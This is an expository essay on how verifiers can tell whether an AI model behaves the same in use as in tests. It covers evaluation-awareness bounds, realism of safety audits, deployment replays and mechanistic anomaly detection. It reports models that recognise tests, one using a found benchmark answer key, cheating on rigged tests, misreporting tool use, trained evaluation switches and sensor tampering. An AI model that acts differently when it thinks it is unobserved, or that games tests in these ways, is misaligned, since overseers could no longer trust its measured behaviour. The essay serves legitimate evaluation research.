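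Prompts can also become common without any attacker. If a phrase that almost nobody used last month appears in a widely shared post, millions of people may paste it into a chatbot the same afternoon. Model A will still fail once in a million answers, but if the phrase is the one that triggers model B's failure, model B will fail for all of them. Wu and Hilton raise a harder case, in which any sign that the model is no longer being tested triggers the failure, so a model that almost never fails in testing could fail often in use.

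## When the model can tell a test from real use

A model can limit its failures to real use only if something in its input distinguishes real use from a test. So far the verifier has tried to tell the model from a target. Here the model is the discriminator instead, and the verifier has to write tests that the model can't tell from real use.

### Swapping the roles

A referee tosses a coin and hands over either a test input or a real one. The input is everything the model sees, including the system prompt, the request, the files, the date and the replies from any tools. We can build a discriminator from the model itself:

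1. Run the model on the input.
2. Run the failure checker on what the model does, and output 1 if the checker reports a failure.

On test inputs, this discriminator outputs 1 as often as the model fails in tests. On real inputs, it outputs 1 as often as the model fails in use. Its advantage is the difference between the two rates. So if no discriminator the size of the model plus the checker can separate test inputs from real ones with an advantage above ε, then

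failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + ε.

The proof applies the transfer bound to inputs instead of answers, and it assumes nothing about the model's aims. If the model fails noticeably more often in use than in tests, then the model and the checker together form a successful discriminator between test inputs and real ones, whether the model is careless or is hostile and waiting for an opportunity.

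Suppose 3,000 clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in tests is at most 0.001. If ε = 0.02, the failure rate in use is at most 0.021. Nearly all of that bound comes from ε, so the verifier should make the tests more realistic rather than run more of them.

The proof uses only one discriminator, but the verifier can't measure that discriminator's advantage without already knowing the failure rate in real use. The verifier therefore needs a claim about a class of discriminators that includes this one. Showing that a small classifier or a weaker trusted model can't tell tests from real use is not enough, because the model being tested may detect cues that they miss.

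It is harder to make a test look like real use when the model is an agent, because an agent can investigate its surroundings. It might open a web page that a simulator would have to invent, or check whether the dates on a set of files make sense. The test then has to fool a discriminator that chooses its own actions.

A model can also fail only in real use without being able to recognise tests in general. Suppose one real input in 1,000 contains something no tester could fake, such as a message signed with a bank's private key. The model could fail on all of those inputs and behave perfectly on the rest. This would add only 0.001 to any discriminator's advantage, but at a million requests a day it would mean 1,000 failures a day.

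The verifier can make ε exactly zero for the first reply by choosing the tests at random. If a company sends each incoming request to a sandbox with probability one half, test inputs and real inputs have the same distribution. The difficulty starts at the second step, when the sandbox has to respond to the agent as the real world would.

### How much the context gives away

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, bounds the same gap using information theory. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the context reveals. If tests and real use are equally likely, *I* runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Let *V* be the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. The bound is

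V ≤ √(2I).

We can derive it as follows:

1. The model's behaviour depends on the situation only through what the model sees, so the behaviour can't reveal more than *I* about the situation.
2. Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use each lie at a distance of *V*/2 from their average. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the KL divergence of each from that average is at least 2(*V*/2)², or *V*²/2.
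3. The mean of those two divergences is exactly the information that the behaviour reveals, so *V*²/2 is at most *I*.

For *I* = 0.02 nats, the gap can be as large as √0.04 = 0.2, even though the context reveals only 3% of the maximum. A simple example nearly reaches this bound. A cue that lets the model guess its situation correctly 60% of the time carries about 0.02 nats. If the model misbehaves exactly when it guesses that the use is real, it misbehaves in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests. To guarantee a gap below 0.01, the context has to reveal less than 0.00005 nats.

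The bound extends to average losses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, shows that if no loss exceeds *B*, the average loss in use differs from the average in tests by at most *B*·√(2I). If *I* is 0.02 nats, a customer-service model that can cost a company at most $100 per conversation could cost, on average, up to $20 more per conversation in use than in tests.

Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that nobody can compute *I* for long conversations. *I* also includes information that no model could use. If every test contained the word "test" encrypted with a public key, and every real input contained the word "real" encrypted the same way, the context would carry the full 0.69 nats and the bound would allow any gap. The role-swapping bound is unaffected by these labels because no discriminator of feasible size can distinguish them.

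In the second paper, Santos-Grueiro also tries to remove the cue from the model instead of from the test, by training the model so that a small network reading its last layer can't recover the cue. In one run, the cue was whether the user posed as a scientist or as a flat-earther, and the failure was agreeing with the flat-earther. As Santos-Grueiro increased the training pressure, the small network's accuracy fell to chance at about half the pressure needed to stop the model from agreeing. Between those two levels, the model still acted on a cue that the network could no longer find.

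### Asking models whether they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not the model acts on that knowledge. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, a mixture of chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one can work badly on another.

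The area under the ROC curve, *A*, is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 12 models, *A* ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest *A* in its family, so later models are probably better still.

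We have to convert these figures to an advantage before using them in the bound. The ROC curve plots the share of tests that the model identifies against the share of real transcripts that it mistakes for tests, as the threshold for calling a transcript a test varies. The largest advantage, *J*, is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal. We assume the curve is concave, as it is when a higher score always means that a test is more likely.

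- A concave curve lies on or above the two straight lines that join its highest point over the diagonal to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is ½ + *J*/2, so *J* is at most 2*A* − 1.
- The curve never rises more than *J* above the diagonal, so it leaves out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − *J*. *A* is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2, which makes *J* at least 1 − √(2(1 − *A*)).

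The advantage lies between 0.53 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 0.31 and 0.52 for the two weakest models. With an ε of 0.53 or more, the role-swapping bound is almost useless for this collection of tests, because Opus 4.6 could pass every one of them and fail in half of its real uses without violating the bound.

These numbers may be too low or too high. Models may hide their ability when questioned, and Li and colleagues know of no work that has tested whether models answer honestly. A question that mentions evaluations may also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have. The real transcripts also came from several models, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. Every model that Li and colleagues tested judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

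### Separating the task from the surroundings

A model can recognize a test by what it is asked to do or by how the test looks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) separated these two cues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants in an AI company. In their simulation, another model played the user and the tools.

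To check the surroundings alone, they summarised the tasks from real sessions in which the institute's staff had used the coding agent Claude Code, then ran the same tasks in the simulation. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. If a model chooses by scoring each transcript separately, its share of correct choices equals *A*, so 62% corresponds to an advantage between 0.13 and 0.24.

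All the models Souly and colleagues tested this way still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions, often because the stakes were so high. They argue that this kind of suspicion does less damage than it seems, because if the same high-stakes tasks occur in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, and its behaviour in the test will still be representative. The argument is correct and agrees with the bound, which only requires test inputs and real inputs to look alike. But it doesn't help with tasks that nobody has yet given to a model outside a test.

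### What models mention unprompted

Verifiers also count how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In the institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it didn't. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 17.1% and 12.7%, respectively. GPT-5 never did so, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

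A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's work on reading a model's internal states. Signs that the model had recognised a test appeared on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A discriminator that looked only for those signs would have an advantage of at least 0.25 in telling the coding benchmark from real conversations. By comparison, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

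Some developers now compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and in ordinary traffic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentions being tested about as often in its developer's safety tests as on real prompts, except in the test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). The report warns that a model that doesn't mention tests may still be aware of them.

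### Recognising a test and acting on it

An advantage of 0.5 allows the rate of a behaviour to differ by up to 50 percentage points between tests and use, but it doesn't show that the rate differs at all. A model may recognise nearly every test and still behave the same way in tests and in use.

The best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter this recognition directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement measured after training may therefore have come from the model noticing the tests more often.

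In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 debugging tasks with a test that no correct program could pass, and told it not to edit the test. Making these tasks much harder to distinguish from real work didn't significantly change how often the model cheated. The researchers call this result preliminary and say it might vary widely with the model, the task and the degree of realism. Some models might, for example, change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure whether they are in a test.

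Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it, so its score overstated its research ability. A model might also misbehave more in a test because it has realised that its actions there have no consequences. The bound covers both cases, since it limits the gap in either direction.

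### Making tests more realistic

Many developers test for misbehaviour with Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model invents a scenario and simulates everyone and everything the tested model interacts with. The resulting transcripts often look artificial. To measure this, researchers show a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and ask which is real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the audit, so 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

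An early remedy was a realism filter, which sends the auditor's less convincing moves back for rewriting. Kissane and colleagues got better results by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the win rate on their debugging tasks from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model learns of its own shutdown and could prevent it, these materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

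They also found that real conversations looked more like tests to the judge when they contained harmful requests. A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, gave the auditor a generator of realistic user messages. Individual messages became harder to distinguish from real ones, but whole audits didn't, because the structure of the story and the harmful scenario still revealed that they were tests.

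Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend more computing power on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts several versions, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and after some rewriting the copy picks the version most like real use. The last column below applies the earlier conversion to the improved audits, with *A* equal to 1 minus the win rate:

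| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, improved audit | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.65 to 0.88 |

The method's audits drift away from what they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms often stopped addressing the goal. The tested model also helps write its own test, so a scheming model could give bad advice on purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it.

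In more realistic audits, signs of misbehaviour also rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that the models had been behaving differently because they recognised the tests, since the scenarios had changed too. The realistic audits were subtler and slower, and rarely contained the blunt provocations that had triggered misbehaviour in GPT-5.5.

Their second method runs the tested model inside the real software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages to the outside world. On coding scenarios, this raised the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but left it at 3% or less for the other four models. Combining the two methods worked best and raised GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 9%. Ahlqvist and colleagues then recreated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, so that models could no longer recognise the test from the task.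 With either method alone, the win rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, so the simulated surroundings were still easy to recognise.

### Replaying real conversations

A verifier with access to real traffic can reuse it instead of inventing scenarios. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. If this classification is used as a discriminator, its advantage over real traffic, measured as the difference in these rates, is 0.003 for the replays and about 0.95 for the traditional evaluations. Other discriminators might do better on the replays.

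Replayed conversations may still carry traces of the older model that wrote the earlier turns. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, and the original model's family still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. OpenAI replayed conversations begun by earlier models in the same series, which may be why such traces caused little trouble.

OpenAI could also check its forecasts after release, which few tests of this kind allow. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases and found that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that much, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4,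 however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. The two rates differ by only about 0.0003, so the bound would permit this error even if the verifier had established an ε of 0.001.

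Tool use is the hardest part to replay, because a new model may run searches or edit files that the old one did not. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. With access to the original session, the code repository and a database of past responses, this model raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the ideal of 50%.

Replays have limits that better simulation won't remove. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also show what people asked an older model to do, so they contain few examples of the powers that a more capable successor will have, and a misaligned successor may misbehave only when it has those powers. Outside auditors can't see private traffic. The average forecast from 100,000 public conversations was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

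### Claiming only what the test covered

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators claim less. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like real use. An average over both contexts can't reveal this difference, because a model that always fails in one context and never in the other has the same average as one that fails half the time in both.

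Their audit procedure, TRACE, starts from a specific claim, estimates the differential by replaying the same tasks in realistic contexts, and then revises the claim to match the result. The claim "the model can do this" still holds, at least for the tested conditions. If the differential is large or unknown, "the model does this 5% of the time" applies only to the test. A claim that a rate stays below a threshold may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it schemes in less than 10% of real uses. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

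One objection is that the procedure needs contexts that the model takes for real use, and a verifier who can build those might as well run every test in them. This is partly answered by the resources that realistic runs require. A verifier can use a few hundred of them to learn how far to trust a much larger set of simpler runs. If the verifier can't build such contexts, TRACE marks the differential as undetermined. This will often happen with the most dangerous behaviour, because there may be no real cases to imitate.

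Developers could also train a model, deliberately or not, to ignore the cues that auditors check while still responding to other cues. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the cues regularly and keeping some secret, which they concede would reduce the problem but not solve it.

A more practical complaint is that restricted claims cover only what a model does in tests, while a customer such as a hospital wants to know what it will do in use. If the verifier can defend a value of ε, it can add ε to the failure rate in tests and give the hospital a figure for the failure rate in use. If it can't, it should say that nobody knows that rate. The hospital can still act on this, for instance by not giving the model permission to delete patient records.

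## Whether matching behaviour shows matching aims

Suppose a verifier has shown that a model acts in use much as a trusted target would. Calling the model aligned takes a further step, from conduct to aims. The full argument goes like this:

1. The target has good aims.
2. No discriminator in the class can tell the model's behaviour in tests from the target's with an advantage above ε.
3. The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
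4. Anything that behaves like the target in tests and in use has the target's aims.
5. Therefore, the model has good aims.

Line 4 can be false even if the first three lines are true. Two nurses might both keep perfect medication records, one to keep patients safe and the other to keep the job, expecting inspections. Their records look the same as long as the inspections continue. The inspections may stop, so the hospital wants to know which nurse it has employed.

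### A theorem about normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro, whose information bound limits how far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use, also proves a theorem about what tests can reveal. In this framework, a hypothesis about a model's alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible history of inputs and actions, perhaps because of some internal objective. The theorem makes three assumptions:

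- The verifier observes behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses include some on which the model responds to cues that it is in a test.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every history that the tests can reach but disagree on some other history.

No test of this kind can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a transcript is a product, with one factor for each of the verifier's messages and one for each of the model's replies. The verifier's factors depend only on the test procedure, and both hypotheses give each reply the same probability. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both, so every discriminator has an advantage of exactly zero, however many samples or how much computing power it has.

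Most of this conclusion follows from the third assumption, which already grants that the two hypotheses match wherever the tests can reach. The proof doesn't use the second assumption. Even a model that can't recognise tests may do something unexpected with an input that nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility, and compares it to the point in philosophy of science that a finite set of observations always fits more than one theory. The theorem is about untested conduct, so it doesn't cover two models that act identically in every history for different reasons.

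Santos-Grueiro illustrates how agents with different aims can behave alike in tests, using a simulation in which agents have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround a bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other also aims to take few steps, so it follows the safe path where it sees guardrails and takes a risky shortcut elsewhere. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

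A third agent relies on guardrails to find its way, so it gets lost without them. This habit causes its failure, though it has no unwanted objective. Even when a model fails in use, therefore, the failure doesn't show that it had bad aims.

### Equal fit, unequal odds

Hypotheses that fit the tests equally well need not be equally probable. For example, a verifier might start with these probabilities:

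| Hypothesis | Before the tests | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 98.9% |
| Misaligned, and would fail | 9% | 0% |
| Misaligned, but would pass | 1% | 1.1% |

The tests eliminated most of the ways the model could have been misaligned, but the odds between the two remaining hypotheses are still 90 to 1, as they were before the tests. Further tests that the model would pass under either hypothesis will never change those odds. The odds have to come from other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model, how similar models turned out, or what researchers find in the model's weights.

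One argument for favourable odds is that good conduct everywhere may be easier for a network to learn than good conduct in tests plus a switch to something else. Santos-Grueiro showed in reply that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, could learn such a switch through ordinary training. The model gave one harmless label when told in its system prompt that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was in real use. On new requests, it chose the right label every time.

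The switch failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. In 2,880 cases, the model gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and neither label about two-thirds of the time. It gave the "evaluation" label for 32% of the reworded evaluation prompts and 35% of the reworded real-use prompts, so its labels no longer distinguished the two. It had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to the idea of an evaluation.

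The demonstration shows that a real language model can contain a switch of this kind, but Santos-Grueiro put it there on purpose. The experiment doesn't measure how often training for good conduct produces a switch that nobody intended, which the verifier needs to know.

### Two mechanisms behind the same output

Two models that give the same outputs may compute them differently, so a verifier who can read the weights has evidence beyond the outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies when a verifier can use this evidence. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same prediction. An AI system that chooses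 actions because the model predicts they will lead to a picture of the diamond might choose to tamper with the cameras.

The same problem arises with aims. On the podcast AXRP (2023), ARC's Mark Xu described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training it never could, so it behaves well. ARC hopes to detect when behaviour that looks good in a new situation comes from a different mechanism than it did in training.

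In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether there is always an efficient procedure for telling two such mechanisms apart. His closest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory.

### A composite number that passes for a prime

If *n* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *n*, then *a*^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*. This is Fermat's little theorem, and it gives a quick test for primes. The test computes this remainder for a random base *a* and rejects *n* if it is not 1. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁴ is 4, so 15 is not prime. The test shows this without finding the factors 3 and 5.

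The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every base *a* that is coprime to it, meaning that *a* and 561 share no factor above 1. To see why, apply Fermat's theorem to each of the three primes:

- *a*² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and therefore so does *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*²)²⁸⁰.
- *a*¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11, and therefore so does *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶.
- *a*¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 17, and therefore so does *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁶)³⁵.

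So *a*⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and hence of 561. This means 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560, rather than because it is prime. Composite numbers with this property are called Carmichael numbers. A base that shares a factor with 561 shows that it is composite, but a random base will almost never share a factor with a Carmichael number whose prime factors are all very large.

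A better test, known as Miller–Rabin, looks at how the calculation arrives at 1. With base 2, the remainders on division by 561 are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

Squaring 67 therefore gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave that remainder would be 1 and 560, because *x*² − 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Since 67 is neither, 561 is not prime. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of all bases can be used to show in this way that it is composite.

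Relying on the weaker test is especially risky when searching for a number that must also have another property. A search for a multiple of 3 that is greater than 3 and passes Fermat's test for every coprime base can't find a prime, so it will return a Carmichael number such as 561. Christiano similarly worries that if real success at an AI's task is rare but successful tampering is common, a search for actions with good predicted results will mostly find tampering.

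### If some mechanisms had no better test

By Christiano's account, mathematicians found efficient ways to detect Carmichael numbers only in the 1970s, centuries after Fermat's test. Christiano knows of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test can separate. Even so, he gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

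One reason for this pessimism is that the claim covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences far beyond AI. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because nobody can yet say precisely what "distinct mechanisms" means. Training might also find the equivalent of Fermat's test without finding the equivalent of Miller–Rabin, which is more complicated.

If no better test existed for some mechanisms, reading the weights would not solve the problem, because study can't supply an efficient procedure that doesn't exist. Rewarding the model for honestly reporting tampering wouldn't work either, since training can't teach it such a procedure. In some sense, the model couldn't detect whether it was tampering. Christiano concludes that any approach meant to work for arbitrarily capable systems would then need to use some other fact about tampering or about how such systems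 make decisions. For example, engineers might make the sensors so secure that doing the task is easier than faking it. Christiano also thinks such measures might be enough for a long time, possibly even for fairly superhuman systems.

The verifier has one advantage when deception is deliberate. As with the role-swapping bound, a model that misbehaves only in use must contain an efficient procedure for telling use from tests, though the verifier may still fail to find it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that read a model's internal features separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but the researchers think high-stakes applications will probably need better methods.

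### Block's machine

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether behaviour can prove intelligence, and their arguments also help with the question of whether it can prove aims. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each message, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types the next line from it.

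Block holds that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant but no evidence of the player's own ability. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

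The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block estimates that an hour's conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument targets a claim about the concept of intelligence.

### What a short conversation rules out

A verifier tests machines that exist, so physical limits matter. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point but argues that passing can still prove a good deal if we tolerate a tiny chance of error. He models the test on interactive proofs, the kind of repeated questioning behind zero-knowledge proofs.

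The argument first infers a general capacity from answers to a sample of questions. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of questions, the chance that it does so on more than 75% of *k* randomly chosen sequences is below e^(−*k*/16). For *k* = 1,000, that chance is less than one in 10²⁷.

Shieber then asks how much memory this capacity would take if the machine looked up its answers. The number of possible question sequences doubles with each extra bit of information they contain. Using estimates from physics, Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. A lookup table would therefore be too large for the universe once the questions contain around 670 bits. At roughly five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800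 words of questions would exceed its capacity.

The questions must be random and unknown to the machine in advance. A verifier who reads someone else's transcript can't confirm either condition, since a developer may have prepared the machine for exactly those questions. The machine must also work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two simultaneous Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other, much like Block's chess player.

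Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a stronger version of the reply, which holds that a program compact enough to exist could pass only by representing abstract concepts, learning and reasoning, much as a mind does. He finds this extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position" on whether compactness could make the difference between having a mind and not having one.

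Block had also imagined compact machines that might lack intelligence, such as a computer that predicts a person's replies by simulating every particle in their body. Shieber reports that Block later said this part of the argument went too far. Either way, passing a test with fresh questions is strong evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show which other mechanism produced the answers.

### Why the reply does not reach aims

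Shieber uses two comparisons to explain the dispute about intelligence, which some philosophers liken to an illness and others to fluency. We can easily believe that Peter is only pretending to be ill in order to miss school. But it would be silly to say that Pietro is only pretending to be fluent in Italian in order to win a scholarship, after we have chatted with him in perfect Italian for an hour.

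Aims are more like the illness. Block makes much the same distinction. A perfect actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. The standard objection to defining desires by behaviour, which Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that what people do also depends on their beliefs and their other desires. A person who wants ice cream won't take a cone they believe is full of axle grease. So one action can come from very different combinations of belief and desire. A model may give careful medical advice because it wants patients to recover, or because it wants more access to the hospital's systems and believes that careful advice is the best way to get it.

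The size argument rules out a lookup table, which would need more storage than the universe has, but it can't distinguish these two models. The second model can imitate the first without a table, using the same ability to recognise good advice that the first model needs. A different aim and a way of detecting opportunities to act on it might add very little to its size. Success on fresh questions about medical ethics therefore shows that a model can predict what the target would do, but not why it does the same.

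A long test can still expose a careless actor, because a model that slips now and then is likely to slip during it. A verifier can also look for situations where the two aims call for different actions, for example by offering the model a way to gain access that would harm a patient. This distinguishes the aims only if the model believes the opportunity is real and worth taking.

### When behaviour is enough

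The hospital might reasonably reply that it doesn't care about the model's aims. If the model behaves like trusted clinicians on every input it ever receives, no patient will be worse off because its aims are different. Similarly, a nurse who works only for fear of inspections does no more harm than a devoted one if inspectors watch the nurse's entire career. To a verifier who cares only about what the model does, the model's aims matter because they help predict its behaviour in untested situations.

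For some systems, the verifier doesn't need that prediction. One example is a program that reads a form with 20 yes-or-no questions and approves or rejects a parking permit. There are 2²⁰ possible forms, or about a million. If the program has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same form, the verifier can run every form and compare the results with the target's. The verifier will then have seen every answer the program can give, whatever its aims, if it has any.

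By Shieber's arithmetic, open conversation allows too many possible exchanges for any table to store the answers, and therefore too many for any verifier to test. Only a tiny share of them will ever take place, but the verifier doesn't know which. An agent also influences what it will face next. Once it obtains administrator rights, for example, it can bring about situations unlike anything in its tests. To predict what it will do then, the verifier has to assume something about why it behaved well before.

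## How a verifier can be strengthened and its power measured

A verifier with less computing power than the model it tests can get help from a stronger party, such as the developer or another AI system, even if that party may lie. If the verifier has the model's weights, it can also examine the model's internal workings. It can measure how much its tests miss by running them on models with known flaws.

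### Help from a prover that may lie

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The zero-knowledge protocol about squares is one example. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The guessing game becomes such a proof if the prover plays the discriminator. Suppose a critic claims that a model's answers are at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target's, but the verifier cannot detect a difference. The verifier shows the critic one answer per round, and the critic guesses which source it came from. If the claim is true, a critic with enough computing power is right 75% of the time. If the two sources are identical, no critic is right more than half the time on average.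 The verifier plays 100 rounds and accepts the claim if the critic guesses correctly at least 63 times. The critic then convinces the verifier about 99.8% of the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second. The test takes 100 samples, however many different answers are possible.

Verifying claims of similarity takes more samples. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) reviews how a prover can help. If a source has N possible outcomes, a verifier alone needs nearly N samples to estimate how many outcomes actually occur, the entropy, or the distance from the uniform distribution. Chiesa and Gur began the study of provers for such problems in 2018, and in 2022 Herman and Rothblum found a two-message protocol that needs only about √N samples. For a million outcomes, this is roughly 1,000 samples instead of nearly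 a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

An honest prover can help by stating the probability *p* of each outcome that the verifier samples. The average of 1/*p* then estimates the number of possible outcomes, because each contributes *p* · 1/*p* = 1 to the expected average. The average of log(1/*p*) estimates the entropy. It is harder to catch a prover that states false probabilities, but the verifier can detect some lies by counting repeated outcomes. For example, if the prover claims a million equally likely outcomes and there are only 10,000, then 1,000 samples will contain about 50 matching pairs on average, rather than the half a pair expected under the claim.

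The verifier also has to keep some of its random choices secret. If the prover sees them all, the best protocol that Du and colleagues report takes about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million outcomes. These methods are impractical for free text, where even √N is far too many samples to collect, but they could work for short records of which actions an agent took.

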